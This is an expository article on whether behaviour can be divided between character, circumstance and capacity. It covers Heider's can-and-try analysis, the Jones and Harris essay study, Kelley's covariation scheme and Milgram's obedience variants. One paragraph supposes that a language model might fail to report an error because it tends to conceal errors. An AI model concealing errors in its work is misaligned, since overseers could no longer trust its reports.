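# Dispositional and situational explanations of behaviour and whether they can be decomposed

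## Character, circumstance and capacity as explanations

People explain what someone did by pointing to the person, the person's surroundings, or both. Psychologists call an explanation dispositional when it cites something lasting in the agent, such as honesty or timidity, and situational when it cites something outside the agent, such as an order or a deadline. Attribution research, the branch of social psychology that studies these everyday explanations, goes back to Fritz Heider, who published *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* in 1958. A further question is whether it makes sense to divide such explanations into shares, such as 70 percent character and 30 percent circumstance, and what anyone would have to measure to do so.

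A clerk in an accounts office enters a wrong figure and does not report it. One colleague thinks the clerk was unwilling, being the sort of person who hides mistakes. Another blames pressure from the manager, who had threatened to dismiss the next person to hold up the accounts. A third thinks the clerk was unable to report the error, having never understood the figures well enough to notice it. More than one of these explanations may be right.

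The explanation people accept for someone's behaviour affects how they judge that person. Weiner and Kukla (1970), in *An Attributional Analysis of Achievement Motivation*, cite a 1964 study by Schmitt about unpaid debts. Schmitt's subjects often invoked a moral obligation when the borrower had the money but would not pay, and rarely did when the borrower was willing to repay but had no money. Weiner and Kukla then asked 20 university students to play schoolteacher and hand out gold stars (reward) or red stars (punishment) for exam results. For the same result, the students treated pupils who had tried more favourably than pupils who had not, and pupils of low ability more favourably than able ones. Lack of effort and lack of ability would both tend to lower a mark, but they had opposite effects on the evaluation. The effect of ability was less robust than that of effort, and disappeared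 when 18 high-school students from a poorer community did the same task.

### Four terms and their borders

A disposition is a stable tendency to act in certain ways under certain conditions, so a single disposition can produce different behaviour in different situations. For example, a clerk who hides errors from harsh managers and reports them to mild ones may have one disposition. Krahe, in *Personality and Social Psychology*, also allows that people respond flexibly to situations while each person's behaviour remains regular. Character means the dispositions that concern what an agent wants, values and is willing to do. Circumstance, or situation, is anything outside the agent that bears on the act, including pressure, instructions and opportunity. Capacity is what the agent is able to do or understand, whether or not it is willing.

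Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, point out that Heider used "disposition" to cover motives, intentions, sentiments and abilities, and that later researchers narrowed it to personality traits. Ability therefore counts as dispositional in much of the older literature, although a person can have an ability and no tendency to use it.

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce new text piece by piece. The text it receives is called a prompt, and may include instructions, documents and a description of the model's role. People offer the same three explanations for a model's conduct because training leaves it with fairly stable tendencies, each prompt puts it in a particular situation, and some tasks are beyond it. If a model does not report an error in a set of accounts, it may tend to conceal errors, it may be following an instruction,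 or it may have failed to detect the error. Researchers use the word "propensity" for how likely a model is, in a given kind of situation, to do something it can do.

These terms overlap, and opportunity is the hardest to classify. Suppose the form for reporting errors sits behind a password that the clerk does not have. The password is outside the clerk, which makes it a circumstance, but it limits what the clerk can do as surely as ignorance would. The clerk is generally able to fill in forms but cannot fill in this one today. The force of pressure also depends partly on character, since a threat of dismissal moves a clerk who fears losing the job and may not move one with private means. Pressure can also shape character, as when ten years under a harsh manager turn a response to pressure into a habit that persists under a kind one.

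Heider (1939) had noticed the general difficulty well before the 1958 book, observing in *Environmental Determinants in Psychological Theories* that the same data can often be organised in several different ways, especially in the sciences that deal with organisms. Classing the password as capacity makes capacity explain more and circumstance less, even though the events in the office are the same.

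### Lewin's formula and Heider's analysis

The best-known statement that behaviour depends on both sides comes from Kurt Lewin, a German-born psychologist and a friend of Heider's. In *Principles of Topological Psychology* (1936), which Heider and his wife Grace translated into English, Lewin wrote it as a formula:

B = f(P, E)

Behaviour is a function of the person and the environment. *Kurt Lewin und Fritz Heider* (Lück, 2021) describes how Lewin and Heider were waiting for a tram in Berlin in the winter of 1926–27 when Lewin used an umbrella to draw a small circle in the snow, representing a person, with an oval around it.

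The formula leaves the form of the function open. P and E might add or multiply, or E might have no effect below some threshold and determine B entirely above it. Without a particular f, nobody can work out how much of B came from P. Lewin's own theory contains a second obstacle to dividing B between P and E. As Malle and Ickes describe it, Lewin explained action as movement through a "subjectively represented life space", meaning the situation as the person takes it to be. Two clerks at neighbouring desks are then in different environments if only one of them hears the manager's remark as a threat, so replacing one clerk with the other changes both P and E.

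Heider filled in part of the function, though as an account of how ordinary people reason about action. An outcome depends on personal force, which comes from such things as motivation and ability, and on environmental force, which comes from constraints, opportunity and luck. Two everyday words organise the analysis. "Can" says whether the action is within the person's reach, and "try" says whether the person is making an effort toward it. McKillip (1975), in *Models of the Attribution Process*, a doctoral dissertation that tested these ideas, reads pages 86–87 of Heider's book as containing one sum and one product:

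Can = Ability + Environmental facility

Outcome = Motivation × Can

Environmental facility is the ease with which the surroundings let the thing happen. Putting the two lines together gives

Outcome = Motivation × (Ability + Environmental facility)

On this reading, ability and an easy task can substitute for each other. If motivation is 2, a clerk with ability 3 in an office with facility 1 gets an outcome of 8, as does a clerk with ability 1 in an office with facility 3. Nothing can substitute for motivation, because if it is 0 the outcome is 0, however able the clerk or simple the form.

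Other writers broadly agree about the product, though some attribute a weaker claim to Heider. Weiner and Kukla report only that he took both "can" and "try" to be necessary. Yates, Jagacinski and Taubman (1979) cite him for the view that people perceive effort and ability as multiplying. They add that researchers had generally assumed the same of actual performance, which studies of people at work later tested. Necessity is a weaker claim than multiplication because it also fits a rule on which the outcome equals the smaller of the two values. That rule also gives zero when either value is zero, but its other predictions differ. If "can" is 5 and "try" is 2, for example, more ability would improve the outcome under the product but not under this rule.

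The sum seems to fit some obstacles better than others. A strong rower can make up for a headwind, and McKillip's gloss has this form: a person can do something when the restraining forces are smaller than the person's power to act. But no amount of bookkeeping skill makes up for the missing password, so in that case opportunity behaves like a factor in a product.

The formula also has no obvious place for the manager's threat. The threat does not make the form harder to fill in; it makes the clerk less inclined to try. Circumstance thus enters twice, once through what the agent can do and once through what the agent wants to do, and anyone who assigns "the situation" a single share has to add up two quite different effects. For pressure, McKillip gives a separate rule from the psychologist Norman Anderson, in which an action results from internal force plus external force. People can run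 this rule backwards, subtracting the external force from the act to estimate the character behind it. McKillip's illustration is a 1961 experiment by Jones, Davis and Gergen, whose participants listened to recorded job interviews. The job of astronaut called for a self-contained person and that of submariner for a sociable one. When applicants came across as the job required, listeners were unsure what they were really like, since wanting the job would explain the performance equally well. When a would-be astronaut came across as sociable, listeners were confident that the sociability was real. (Observers also make systematic errors in this subtraction.)

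Scholars dispute how much of this Heider would have wanted to defend. Malle and Ickes argue that the division between person and situation was never central to his theory, and that he cared more about the difference between intentional and unintentional behaviour. They separate the question of why someone succeeded or failed from the question of why someone did a thing on purpose. The product of "can" and "try" answers the first question. It does little to explain why a clerk who saw the error and could have reported it kept quiet, because that requires the clerk's reason, which was to protect a friend. Reisenzein and Rudolph, in *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology*, relay the same criticism from Malle, but attribute the neglect of reasons partly to poor communication between disciplines, because philosophers had been modelling explanations by reasons since at least the 1960s.

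The rules may not be empirical claims at all. *Programming Common Sense*, an article in the journal *Human Relations*, argues that Heider's analysis spells out what everyday accounts of action already mean. It presents a computer model of the analysis and shows that several published findings of attribution research follow from it logically. The argument seems right about zero effort, since someone who in no sense tried to report an error did not report it on purpose, and no experiment could show otherwise. But it seems wrong about quantities, because we have to measure whether twice the effort brings twice the result, and whether it does so equally for skilled and unskilled people.

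### How factors combine

Factors combine additively when each contributes the same amount whatever the level of the others. For example, a threat might lower reporting by 20 errors in every 100, from 90 to 70 among conscientious clerks and from 50 to 30 among reluctant ones. Factors combine multiplicatively when each scales the effect of the others, so if one is zero, the result is zero. A threat that halves reporting would lower it from 90 to 45 among the conscientious clerks and from 50 to 25 among the reluctant ones, and would make no difference among clerks who already report nothing.

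An interaction is the difference between the joint effect of two factors and the sum of their separate effects. If training alone raises reports from 10 to 20 in 100, and a confidential channel alone raises them from 10 to 30, then adding the two effects to the starting figure gives 40. If the actual figure with both is 60, the interaction is 20.

A factor's share of variance is the fraction of the differences in behaviour within a given sample that is associated with that factor. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the additive example, the four groups report 90, 70, 50 and 30, so the mean is 60 if the groups are of equal size. Character shifts the figure by 20 in either direction, which gives a variance of 400, and the threat shifts it by 10, which gives 100. Character therefore accounts for 80 percent of the total variance and the threat for 20 percent.

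An odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies the odds of an act, which are the chance that it occurs divided by the chance that it does not. If a factor raises the share of errors a clerk reports from 20 percent (odds of 1 to 4) to 50 percent (odds of 1 to 1), the odds ratio is 4. For a second clerk who already reports 80 percent of errors, the same ratio raises the share to about 94 percent, a gain of 14 points instead of 30.

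Whether there is an interaction, and how large it is, depends on which of these scales one uses. On the additive scale, the interaction between training and the confidential channel is 20. On the multiplicative scale there is none, because training doubles the reports, the channel triples them, and 10 × 2 × 3 is 60, the figure for both together. The odds scale predicts about 49 for both, which leaves an interaction of about 11. Taking logarithms turns any product of positive numbers into a sum, so for data like these, whether the factors add or multiply depends partly on the units.

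Some interactions between factors remain whatever scale is used to measure the outcome. A pattern that includes a true zero is one example, because zero has no logarithm. Another is the crossover, where the direction of one factor's effect depends on the level of the other. *Analysis of Social Balance* (2016), a teaching chapter, uses the sayings about friends of friends and enemies of enemies. If friendship is scored as +1 and enmity as −1, and the two scores are multiplied, a friend's friend and an enemy's enemy both come out at +1, while a friend's enemy and an enemy's friend come out at −1. Neither relation has any effect when averaged over the other, but together they determine the answer completely, so each relation alone accounts for 0 percent of the variance and their interaction for 100 percent. The chapter reports that data from a web experiment fitted this multiplying model very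 well.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"How much was character and how much was circumstance?" can mean at least three things.

An explanation may concern a single act, such as one clerk's failure to report an error. It usually takes the form of a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened had one factor been different. For example, the clerk would have reported the error if the manager had made no threat. The shares of an outcome that counterfactuals assign to different factors need not sum to 100 percent. Suppose reporting takes both willingness and access to the form. If a clerk has both and reports, removing either would have prevented the report, so each seems to account for all of it. If a clerk has neither, supplying only one would have changed nothing, so each seems to account for none of the failure to report.

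The question may instead be why agents differ, which is what a share of variance measures. The answer depends on the sample as well as the agents. If every clerk in the sample works under the same threat, the threat explains none of the differences between them, and character's share rises from 80 percent to 100, even though the threat still reduces each clerk's reports by 20 in every 100. If conscientious clerks tend to leave harsh managers, character and threat vary together, and part of the variance cannot be attributed to either alone.

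People understandably confuse these two questions, because comparisons are often the only evidence about a single act. McKillip summarises a scheme that the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed in 1967, in which an observer checks whether other people do the same, whether this person does the same elsewhere, and whether the behaviour recurs over time. If all the clerks under one manager keep quiet and the same clerks speak up under another, the observer would suspect that the manager is the cause. That is good evidence about the pattern, but the clerk who kept quiet this afternoon may simply not have noticed the error.

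The question may instead be what would change the behaviour. Susan Fiske (2010), a social psychologist, notes that people can understand and predict events without being able to control them. Even when a formula is correct, the change it recommends depends on the agent. McKillip's version of Heider's formula multiplies ability by motivation, so one more unit of ability raises the outcome by the amount of motivation. Training that adds one unit of ability would therefore raise the outcome by 2 for a clerk with motivation 2, but would be a waste of money for a clerk with motivation 0. The remedy also doesn't have to match the cause. Software that automatically flags wrong figures would reveal the error whether the clerk was dishonest, frightened or baffled.

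## How readers judged essays written to order

Someone who acts under orders may or may not agree with them, so an observer who knows about the orders should allow for them when judging what the person thinks. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), the social psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris tested how far people do this. They gave 51 psychology students at Duke University an essay of about 200 words on Cuba under its communist leader, Fidel Castro, and told them that an undergraduate at the University of North Carolina had written it in a political science exam.

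Some of the essays defended Castro's Cuba and others attacked it. The exam question above each essay either told the writer which side to take or left the choice open. The students then estimated the writer's true attitude on ten questionnaire items, which gave a score between 10 (most hostile to Castro) and 70 (most favourable). The averages were as follows.

| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Gap |
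|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam question set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

The readers allowed for the orders, since the gap between the two essays was only half as wide when the exam question had set the side. But a gap of 21 points remained, which psychologists came to call an error. If the exam question fully accounts for the essay, a student who admires Castro and a student who loathes him would both have written it, so the essay is no evidence of which one did. Readers should then give the same rating to writers assigned to either side, presumably near their idea of an ordinary student. (The readers' own attitudes averaged 32.2.) Jones and Harris concluded that people treat a performance as more informative than "a rational analysis of act and context would suggest".

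The tendency to infer a matching disposition from behaviour that the situation has constrained is now called the correspondence bias. The better-known term "fundamental attribution error" comes from the psychologist Lee Ross, who proposed in 1977 that people make this inference because they mistakenly believe that dispositions are strong causes of behaviour and situations weak ones. People often use the two terms as synonyms, but someone can accept that the tendency exists and reject Ross's explanation of it.

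### What Jones and Harris ruled out

Some readers may not have noticed or believed the exam question, so Jones and Harris ran a second experiment with 97 students. This time the essay was the opening statement for a college debate, and the team's adviser had either assigned the side or let the debater choose it. Debaters often defend positions they do not hold. The readers understood the constraint, and those who read an assigned defence of Castro rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Readers still rated the assigned defenders at 41.3 and the assigned critics at 23.7. Some readers first had to write an assigned essay themselves, which should have reminded them how little such an essay reveals, but this had no systematic effect.

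A third experiment used tape-recorded speeches for and against racial segregation. The speakers had received a list of ready-made arguments, so fluency was weaker evidence that they believed what they said. Again, the side taken in the speech affected the ratings whether or not the speaker had chosen it.

The averages don't show how much readers disagreed. In the exam experiment, the variance of the ratings for assigned pro-Castro essays was 148, compared with 18 or less in each of the other three conditions. Jones and Harris suspected that some readers relied mainly on the essay, while others dismissed it almost entirely because it had been assigned. A single figure for how much readers credit to the situation would describe few of them accurately.

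Jones and Harris also had doubts about the charge of irrationality. A student can refuse an assignment, and even one who obeys decides which arguments to use and how warmly to put them. Jones and Harris expected the effect to vanish if the speaker was given a finished speech and put under strong pressure to read it out. In their debate experiment, readers used the debater's remaining freedom as evidence. They rated the debater's attitude at 33 when a debater told to defend Castro wrote a balanced essay instead, and at about 40 when one told to attack him wrote a similar essay. Readers drew different conclusions from similar essays because they took the orders into account.

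### Kelley's analysis of variance

An observer has to compare an act with other acts to say how much of it the situation explains. Kelley modelled his scheme of comparisons on the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the variance in a set of results among the factors that differ between them. *A Probabilistic Contrast Model of Causal Induction* (Cheng and Novick, 1990) describes the factors in Kelley's scheme as persons, the objects they respond to, and occasions. Kelley called the three kinds of evidence consensus (high if other people respond in the same way), distinctiveness (high if this person responds differently to other objects) and consistency (high if this person responds to the same object in the same way on other occasions).

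McArthur (1972), in *The How and What of Why*, tested Kelley's scheme with sentences such as "John laughs at the comedian". Suppose John and Mary both watch the same two comedians on each of two evenings, and a laugh scores 1 and silence 0. John laughs all four times and Mary never does. The mean of the eight scores is 0.5, and each score is 0.5 away from it, so the variance is 0.25. John's average is 1 and Mary's is 0, and this difference accounts for all of the variance. The two comedians have the same average, and so do the two evenings. Consensus and distinctiveness are low and consistency is high, so Kelley's observer concludes that John laughs because of something about John. If John and Mary had both always laughed at the first comedian and never at the second, the difference between the comedians would have accounted for all of the variance.

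McArthur gave 64 Yale undergraduates sentences of this kind with information about consensus, distinctiveness and consistency, and gave another 23 the sentences alone. When the information suggested that the person was the cause, students named the person 86 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those given only the sentences. When it suggested the object, they named the object 61 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent. People can evidently reason in roughly the way Kelley described, but the students used consensus less than the other evidence. Consensus accounted for about 6 percent of the variance in how often they named the person, and distinctiveness for about 22 percent.

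McArthur also found signs that students preferred to explain events by the person involved. Students who were given no further information read statements such as "Sue is afraid of the dog" and "Ralph trips over Joan's feet while dancing". For four such everyday events, they named the person, such as Sue or Ralph, as the cause 35 times and the other element, such as the dog or Joan's feet, only 3 times, although fierce dogs are surely at least as common as timid people.

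Cheng and Novick doubt that results like these reveal biased reasoning, because Kelley's three kinds of evidence don't cover every combination of person and stimulus. Suppose John always laughs at the first comedian and never at the second, and Mary never laughs at the first. This evidence doesn't show how Mary responds to the second comedian. If she never laughs at the second either, persons, comedians and their interaction each account for exactly a third of the variance. If she always laughs at the second, the interaction accounts for all of it. Observers who make different assumptions about Mary's response will give different answers, and each may be reasoning correctly from what they assumed.

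The same gap could explain one of the clearest apparent mistakes. When almost everyone laughs at this comedian, and John laughs at almost every comedian and has always laughed at this one, nothing in the evidence varies with the laughter, so strictly there is no cause to name. Yet 45 percent of McArthur's students named the person. That is reasonable if they assumed that other people laugh less readily than John at other comedians. Cheng and Novick accounted for the missing information in an experiment and concluded that the inference itself was unbiased. The preference for the person also varies between studies. In one by Friedrich Försterling, people rated the person, the object and the occasion almost equally (8.2, 8.0 and 8.5 out of 10) when the evidence for each was equally strong.

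### Discounting

The readers of the Castro essays could not make Kelley's comparisons because they had only one essay by one writer. In such cases an observer has to rely on assumptions about how causes combine. Under Kelley's discounting principle, an observer gives a possible cause less weight when another plausible cause is also present. A reader who learns that the exam question demanded a defence of Castro should therefore become less sure that the writer admires Castro, by an amount that depends on how the causes combine.

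When an effect has several sufficient causes, any one of them is enough to produce it. A power cut is enough to keep a lamp dark, and so is a broken bulb. Someone who finds the lamp dark and then learns of the power cut no longer has reason to suspect the bulb. When an effect has several necessary causes, it occurs only if all of them are present. A clerk must be willing and have access to the form to report an error, so a report shows that the clerk was willing. Learning that the form was within reach doesn't weaken that conclusion.

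An alternative account, which *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution* calls a "principle of minimum causation", is that people stop looking once they know of a cause sufficient to explain the event, so the mere presence of other possible causes matters less. On either account, someone who calls the Castro readers irrational has to treat the exam question as sufficient by itself, like the power cut. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, argue that much of the literature took this for granted, although Kelley had said clearly that complete discounting should not be expected in every case. They cite a 1980 study by Steven Sherman in which fewer than 70 percent of university students complied with an instruction to write in favour of a controversial school policy. If some opponents of Castro would refuse to defend him, his supporters will make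 up a larger share of the students who do defend him than of the whole class.

### The inference as a calculation

Walker and colleagues turn this into a model in which the situation and the person's disposition together set the probability of an act:

log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

Here a is the probability that the person performs the act, s is the push from the situation and d is the push from the disposition. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. If s and d are both 0, the person is as likely to perform the act as not.

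In a simplified version, a class of 100 students has 20 who support Castro (d = 2) and 80 who oppose him (d = −2). If they were free to choose (s = 0), 88 percent of the supporters and 12 percent of the opponents would write in his favour. An instruction to defend him adds 2 to everyone's log-odds of doing so, which raises the figures to 98 and 50 percent respectively.

Suppose a reader who knows all this sees a defence of Castro written under instruction. Nearly all of the 20 supporters and 40 of the 80 opponents would have written one. The chance that the writer is a supporter is therefore about 20 in 60, or 33 percent, up from 20 percent before the reader saw the essay. This is Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by how likely it made the evidence. If an instruction to attack Castro is equally strong in the other direction (s = −2), the chances that the writer is a supporter in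 each of the four conditions are as follows.

| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro |
|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 65% | 3% |
| Exam question set the side | 33% | 11% |

The order of the four figures is the same as in the Castro study, although this reader makes no mistakes. The calculation also reproduces the prediction that Jones and Harris had set out to test, which was that choice matters more when the opinion is unexpected. Removing the writer's choice moves the estimate by 32 points for the unpopular essay and by 8 points for the popular one. In their debate experiment the corresponding differences were 16 points and 1 point on the attitude scale. (The exam experiment showed a difference in the same direction that was too small to be statistically reliable.)

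As with the clerks' reports, whether the factors interact depends on the scale. The instruction adds 2 to everyone's log-odds of complying, but it raises compliance by 38 percentage points among opponents and by 10 among supporters.

Only a much stronger instruction would justify complete discounting. If 98 percent of opponents also complied, the essay would leave the reader's estimate at just over 20 percent, almost where it began. In Walker and colleagues' fuller model, attitudes vary continuously and 88 percent of neutral students comply with the instruction. Discounting in that model becomes nearly complete only when compliance passes about 98 percent.

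The model also accounts for a result that is hard to reconcile with Ross's explanation. In 1982 George Quattrone gave people an essay about legalising marijuana and told some of them that its author already held the view it expressed. These readers still inferred that the experimenters had been pressing the author in that direction. If people simply neglected situations, they should have found the known attitude a sufficient explanation. In the model, readers infer pressure from an essay for the same reason they infer an attitude, because an act is evidence for anything that would have made it more likely.

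This does not prove that the Castro readers reasoned well. Walker and colleagues chose plausible values rather than fitting them to the data, so the values reproduce the pattern of the ratings but do not establish whether the gap should have been 21 points or, say, 10. They also acknowledge that readers could produce the same ratings by making two mistakes, wrongly thinking an instruction irresistible and then failing to discount the essay as that belief requires. And a theorist could justify almost any judgement by supposing that readers underestimate situations, but this would only restate the original bias in terms of probability.

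Separating these possibilities requires asking readers how much compliance they expect. Michael Morris and Richard Larrick did this in 1995, when they repeated the Castro study and asked each reader how likely supporters and opponents were to write the essay with and without instructions. On average, the readers expected about 85 percent compliance, and the attitudes they inferred were consistent with their own estimates. This is the best evidence against an error in the reasoning itself. The estimates could still have been wrong, but Sherman's figure, from a different topic, suggests that readers may, if anything, expect too much compliance, while Ross's theory implies that they expect too little.

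### Explaining an act by imagining it otherwise

The Castro readers estimated the student's attitude, and nobody asked them why the student had written the essay. A reader could consistently think that the student rather liked Castro and wrote the essay because of the exam question. Explaining an act means choosing among its causes, some of which the observer may already know.

Brockbank, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Without his cookies, he's just a monster*, studied this choice with a computer game in which both causes were visible. In each harvest, one of two farmers, Hope or Prudence, takes up to ten steps across a grid, picking berries from trees. Some trees show how many berries they hold and others don't. Hope expects eight berries from each unmarked tree and Prudence expects two, so they plan different routes. This optimism or pessimism is the trait, and the situation is which of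 two opposite corners the farmer starts in. A harvest succeeds if the farmer collects at least 20 berries.

The researchers proposed that people explain a harvest by imagining how it would have gone if something had been different. To judge the role of the trait, they imagine the other farmer starting from the same corner, and to judge the role of the situation, they imagine the same farmer starting from the other corner. On this account, people see a cause as stronger the more often changing it would have reversed the result. A computer model simulated this by sampling 1,000 alternative routes for each change and counting how many turned success into failure or failure into success.

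The researchers divided 150 people into five groups of 30, and all of them watched the same 20 harvests. One group judged whether the result would have been different with the other starting corner, and a second judged whether it would have been different with the other farmer's outlook. A third group judged how far the corner had caused the result, and a fourth judged how far the outlook had. The fifth group placed a slider between the two causes.

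The model's predictions of what would have happened correlated with people's judgements at 0.82 for the starting corner (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation), but at only 0.37 for the trait, which could have been chance. People agreed with one another almost as well about the trait as about the corner, so careless answers do not explain the difference. They seem to have shared an idea of what a more cautious farmer would have done that the model did not capture. People may find it easier to picture someone standing in a different place than the same person with a different outlook.

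People's own judgements of what would have happened predicted the causal judgements better than the model's did, with correlations of 0.79 for the corner and 0.61 for the trait. But simple rules of thumb, such as whether there were rich trees near the start, predicted the causal judgements better overall, although the imagined alternatives were the better predictor for 20 of the 30 people who judged the trait and 22 of the 30 who judged the corner. The evidence that people explain acts by simulating alternatives is therefore suggestive at best.

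Positions on the slider closely followed the relative strength of the two causes as the other groups had rated them, with a correlation of 0.87. So people will readily divide an outcome between trait and situation when asked to. But the slider gave them no other way to answer, and its midpoint could mean either that both causes were decisive or that neither mattered.

### Reasons

The farmers had no reasons for being optimistic or for starting where they did, but people do most things for reasons. Malle objects that dividing an intentional act between person and situation leaves out the agent's reason, and this objection applies to the Castro essays too. A student may defend Castro because the question demanded it and the student wanted to pass. The demand is outside the student and the wish to pass is inside, but both are part of one reason, and neither would have produced the essay without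 the other. Walker and colleagues report that John Sabini and colleagues made a related point about the Castro study in 2001. They argued that the experimenters' "situation" can equally well be described as a disposition, such as the need to please whoever is in charge, which outweighed the need to speak one's mind.

This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to attribute 60 percent of the essay to the exam question and 40 percent to the student. But however we label the wish to pass, there is still an answer to whether the student would have defended Castro without the instruction, and to how many other students would have complied. Some evidence also supports Malle's view of what people attend to. Brockbank and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Malle and Jess Holbrook in which people who read about everyday activities inferred the agents' intentions and beliefs more readily than their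 traits.

Malle also reviewed 173 studies in a 2006 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results). Brockbank and colleagues present it as mixed evidence for the fundamental attribution error, with results that depended on factors such as how close the people involved were. But as its title indicates, the review was about a separate claim, the actor-observer asymmetry, which is the idea that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by character. The Castro readers judged only strangers, and if people also gave character too much weight when explaining their own behaviour, the error would exist without the asymmetry.

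## What changed obedience in Milgram's experiments

The readers of the Castro essays had to guess how many people follow an instruction they disagree with. In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, counted how many people would follow an instruction that seemed to require hurting a stranger. He then varied the circumstances to see how the number changed.

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes the first experiment. Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from around New Haven, supposedly for a study of memory. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but worked for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would teach and who would learn, but both slips were marked "Teacher", so the accountant always became the learner. The experimenter, in a grey technician's coat, strapped the learner into a chair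 in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist.

The teacher tested the learner's memory for pairs of words. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches on a shock generator, which ran from 15 to 450 volts. The learner received no shocks. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall. He pounded again at 315 and then fell silent, and the experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter worked through four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on." He ended the session if the teacher still refused after the fourth.

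Of the 40 men, 26 reached 450 volts. The other 14 gave a last shock of between 300 and 375 volts. Fourteen Yale psychology students who read a description of the procedure had predicted that about 1 person in 100 would reach the end. The men who obeyed were often distressed. Many participants sweated, trembled and stuttered, and 14 of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter.

### The other versions

Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment between August 1961 and May 1962, most with 40 participants and some with 20. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) combined the results in *Meta-Milgram* and checked them against Milgram's handwritten data sheets in the Yale archive. Most versions differ in one or two respects from a baseline in which the learner sits in the next room and cries out.

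| Version | Went to 450 volts | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Learner in next room, no cries (the 1963 report) | 26 of 40 | 65 |
| Learner in next room, cries out (baseline) | 25 of 40 | 62.5 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40 |
| Teacher holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30 |
| Learner is the teacher's friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15 |
| Experimenter leaves, with a phone number to reach him | 9 of 40 | 22.5 |
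| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10 |
| Two fellow teachers urge the participant on | 29 of 40 | 72.5 |
| Another person gives the shocks | 37 of 40 | 92.5 |
| Two experimenters disagree about going on | 4 of 20 | 20 |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 | 2.5 |
| Women as teachers | 26 of 40 | 65 |
| Shabby office in Bridgeport, learner mentions heart trouble | 19 of 40 | 47.5 |

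Milgram's participants did not choose which version of the experiment they took part in, whereas clerks can leave a harsh manager, so the table is much better evidence about circumstances than any survey of offices. But this holds only if the people he tested in different months were similar, because he ran the versions one after another instead of assigning people to them at random.

Small differences in the table mean little. In two further versions, the learner mentioned heart trouble. These versions differed only in which actors played the learner and the experimenter, yet 26 of 40 participants obeyed in one and 20 of 40 in the other. They are also the Yale versions most similar to the Bridgeport version, in which 19 of 40 obeyed. Chance could easily produce the gap between Yale and Bridgeport, though textbooks often present it as proof that a prestigious setting produces obedience.

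When participants chose the voltage themselves, only one in 40 gave the highest shock, so a desire to hurt people cannot explain the baseline figure. The 92.5 percent figure is harder to interpret because participants in that version only read out the words while someone else pressed the switches. Milgram had therefore changed the task as well as the pressure to do it.

### Who would have obeyed where

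Each person took part in only one version, so the table does not show who would have obeyed in which. Suppose its percentages hold for people in general, so that 62.5 percent obey when the learner cries out in the next room and 30 percent obey when they have to hold his hand down. These figures are consistent with two very different populations. In the first, which is the natural reading, 30 percent would obey in both versions, 32.5 percent only when the learner is in the next room, and 37.5 percent in neither. In the second, nobody would obey in both, 62.5 percent would obey only when the learner is in the next room, 30 percent only when they have to hold his hand down, and 7.5 percent in neither. The second population would be very strange, but our reasons for ruling it out come from what we know about people, since the table fits both equally well.

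The figures show that at least 32.5 percent of people would have acted differently in the two versions. For a man who obeyed at a distance, the chance that he would have refused to hold the learner's hand down is therefore at least 52 percent (32.5 out of 62.5) and could be as high as 100 percent.

The table is also nearly useless for deciding whether the effects of circumstances add or multiply, because Milgram seldom combined two changes. Holding the learner's hand lowered obedience by 32.5 points, and the experimenter's absence lowered it by 40. If these effects added, combining the changes would leave obedience at minus 10 percent, which is impossible. If they multiplied, about 11 percent would obey, and if they added on the log-odds scale, about 7 percent would. In a group of 40, the last two predictions amount to about four people and three, which is too small a difference to tell them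 apart.

### Fourteen properties at once

Haslam and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the circumstances statistically. They left out two versions of the experiment in which obeying meant stopping. In one of these, the experimenter told the teacher to stop while the learner urged the teacher to continue, and all 20 participants stopped. In the other 21 versions, 43.6 percent of the 740 participants went to 450 volts. They coded each version on 14 properties and fitted a model in which each property shifts the log-odds of obeying by a fixed amount, much as the instruction did in Walker and colleagues' model of the Castro study.

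Eight properties of the experiments made a statistically reliable difference to obedience. Converted to odds ratios, the coefficients imply that letting the teacher choose the voltage divided the odds of obeying by about 16, rebellious peers by about 12, and having a friend or relative as the learner by about 8. Disagreement between experimenters divided the odds by 7 and the experimenter's absence by 3. Having someone else give the shocks multiplied them by 9. Physical closeness to the learner also reduced obedience.

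The eighth result is surprising, because the odds of obedience were nearly four times as high when a fellow participant took over the experimenter's role. Only two versions of the experiment, with 20 people each, included this change, and the experimenter was also out of the room in both, so there was little data for estimating its effect. Haslam and colleagues warn that the finding may be unreliable.

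The whole model scored 0.30 on a measure that resembles a share of variance. Properties on the experimenter's side contributed about 0.13 and those on the learner's side about 0.12. These similar contributions fit a remark by the Polish psychologist Dariusz Doliński, quoted in Medical Xpress (2024), that whoever spares the learner harms the experimenter, and vice versa. As Haslam and colleagues point out, Milgram may not have varied the two sides equally strongly, so the figures do not show that both influence people about equally in general. The remaining 0.70 includes chance and everything about the sessions that nobody coded, as well as any effect of character.

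### Funder and Ozer's conversion

Milgram's results became a standard argument for the power of situations over personality. Walter Mischel and other critics of traits had complained that trait scores rarely correlate with behaviour above 0.30 or 0.40. In 1983 the personality psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer converted some famous situational effects to correlations so that they could be compared with those figures. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter in which Funder describes their analysis, gives the following correlations, ignoring the sign.

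| Circumstance | Behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
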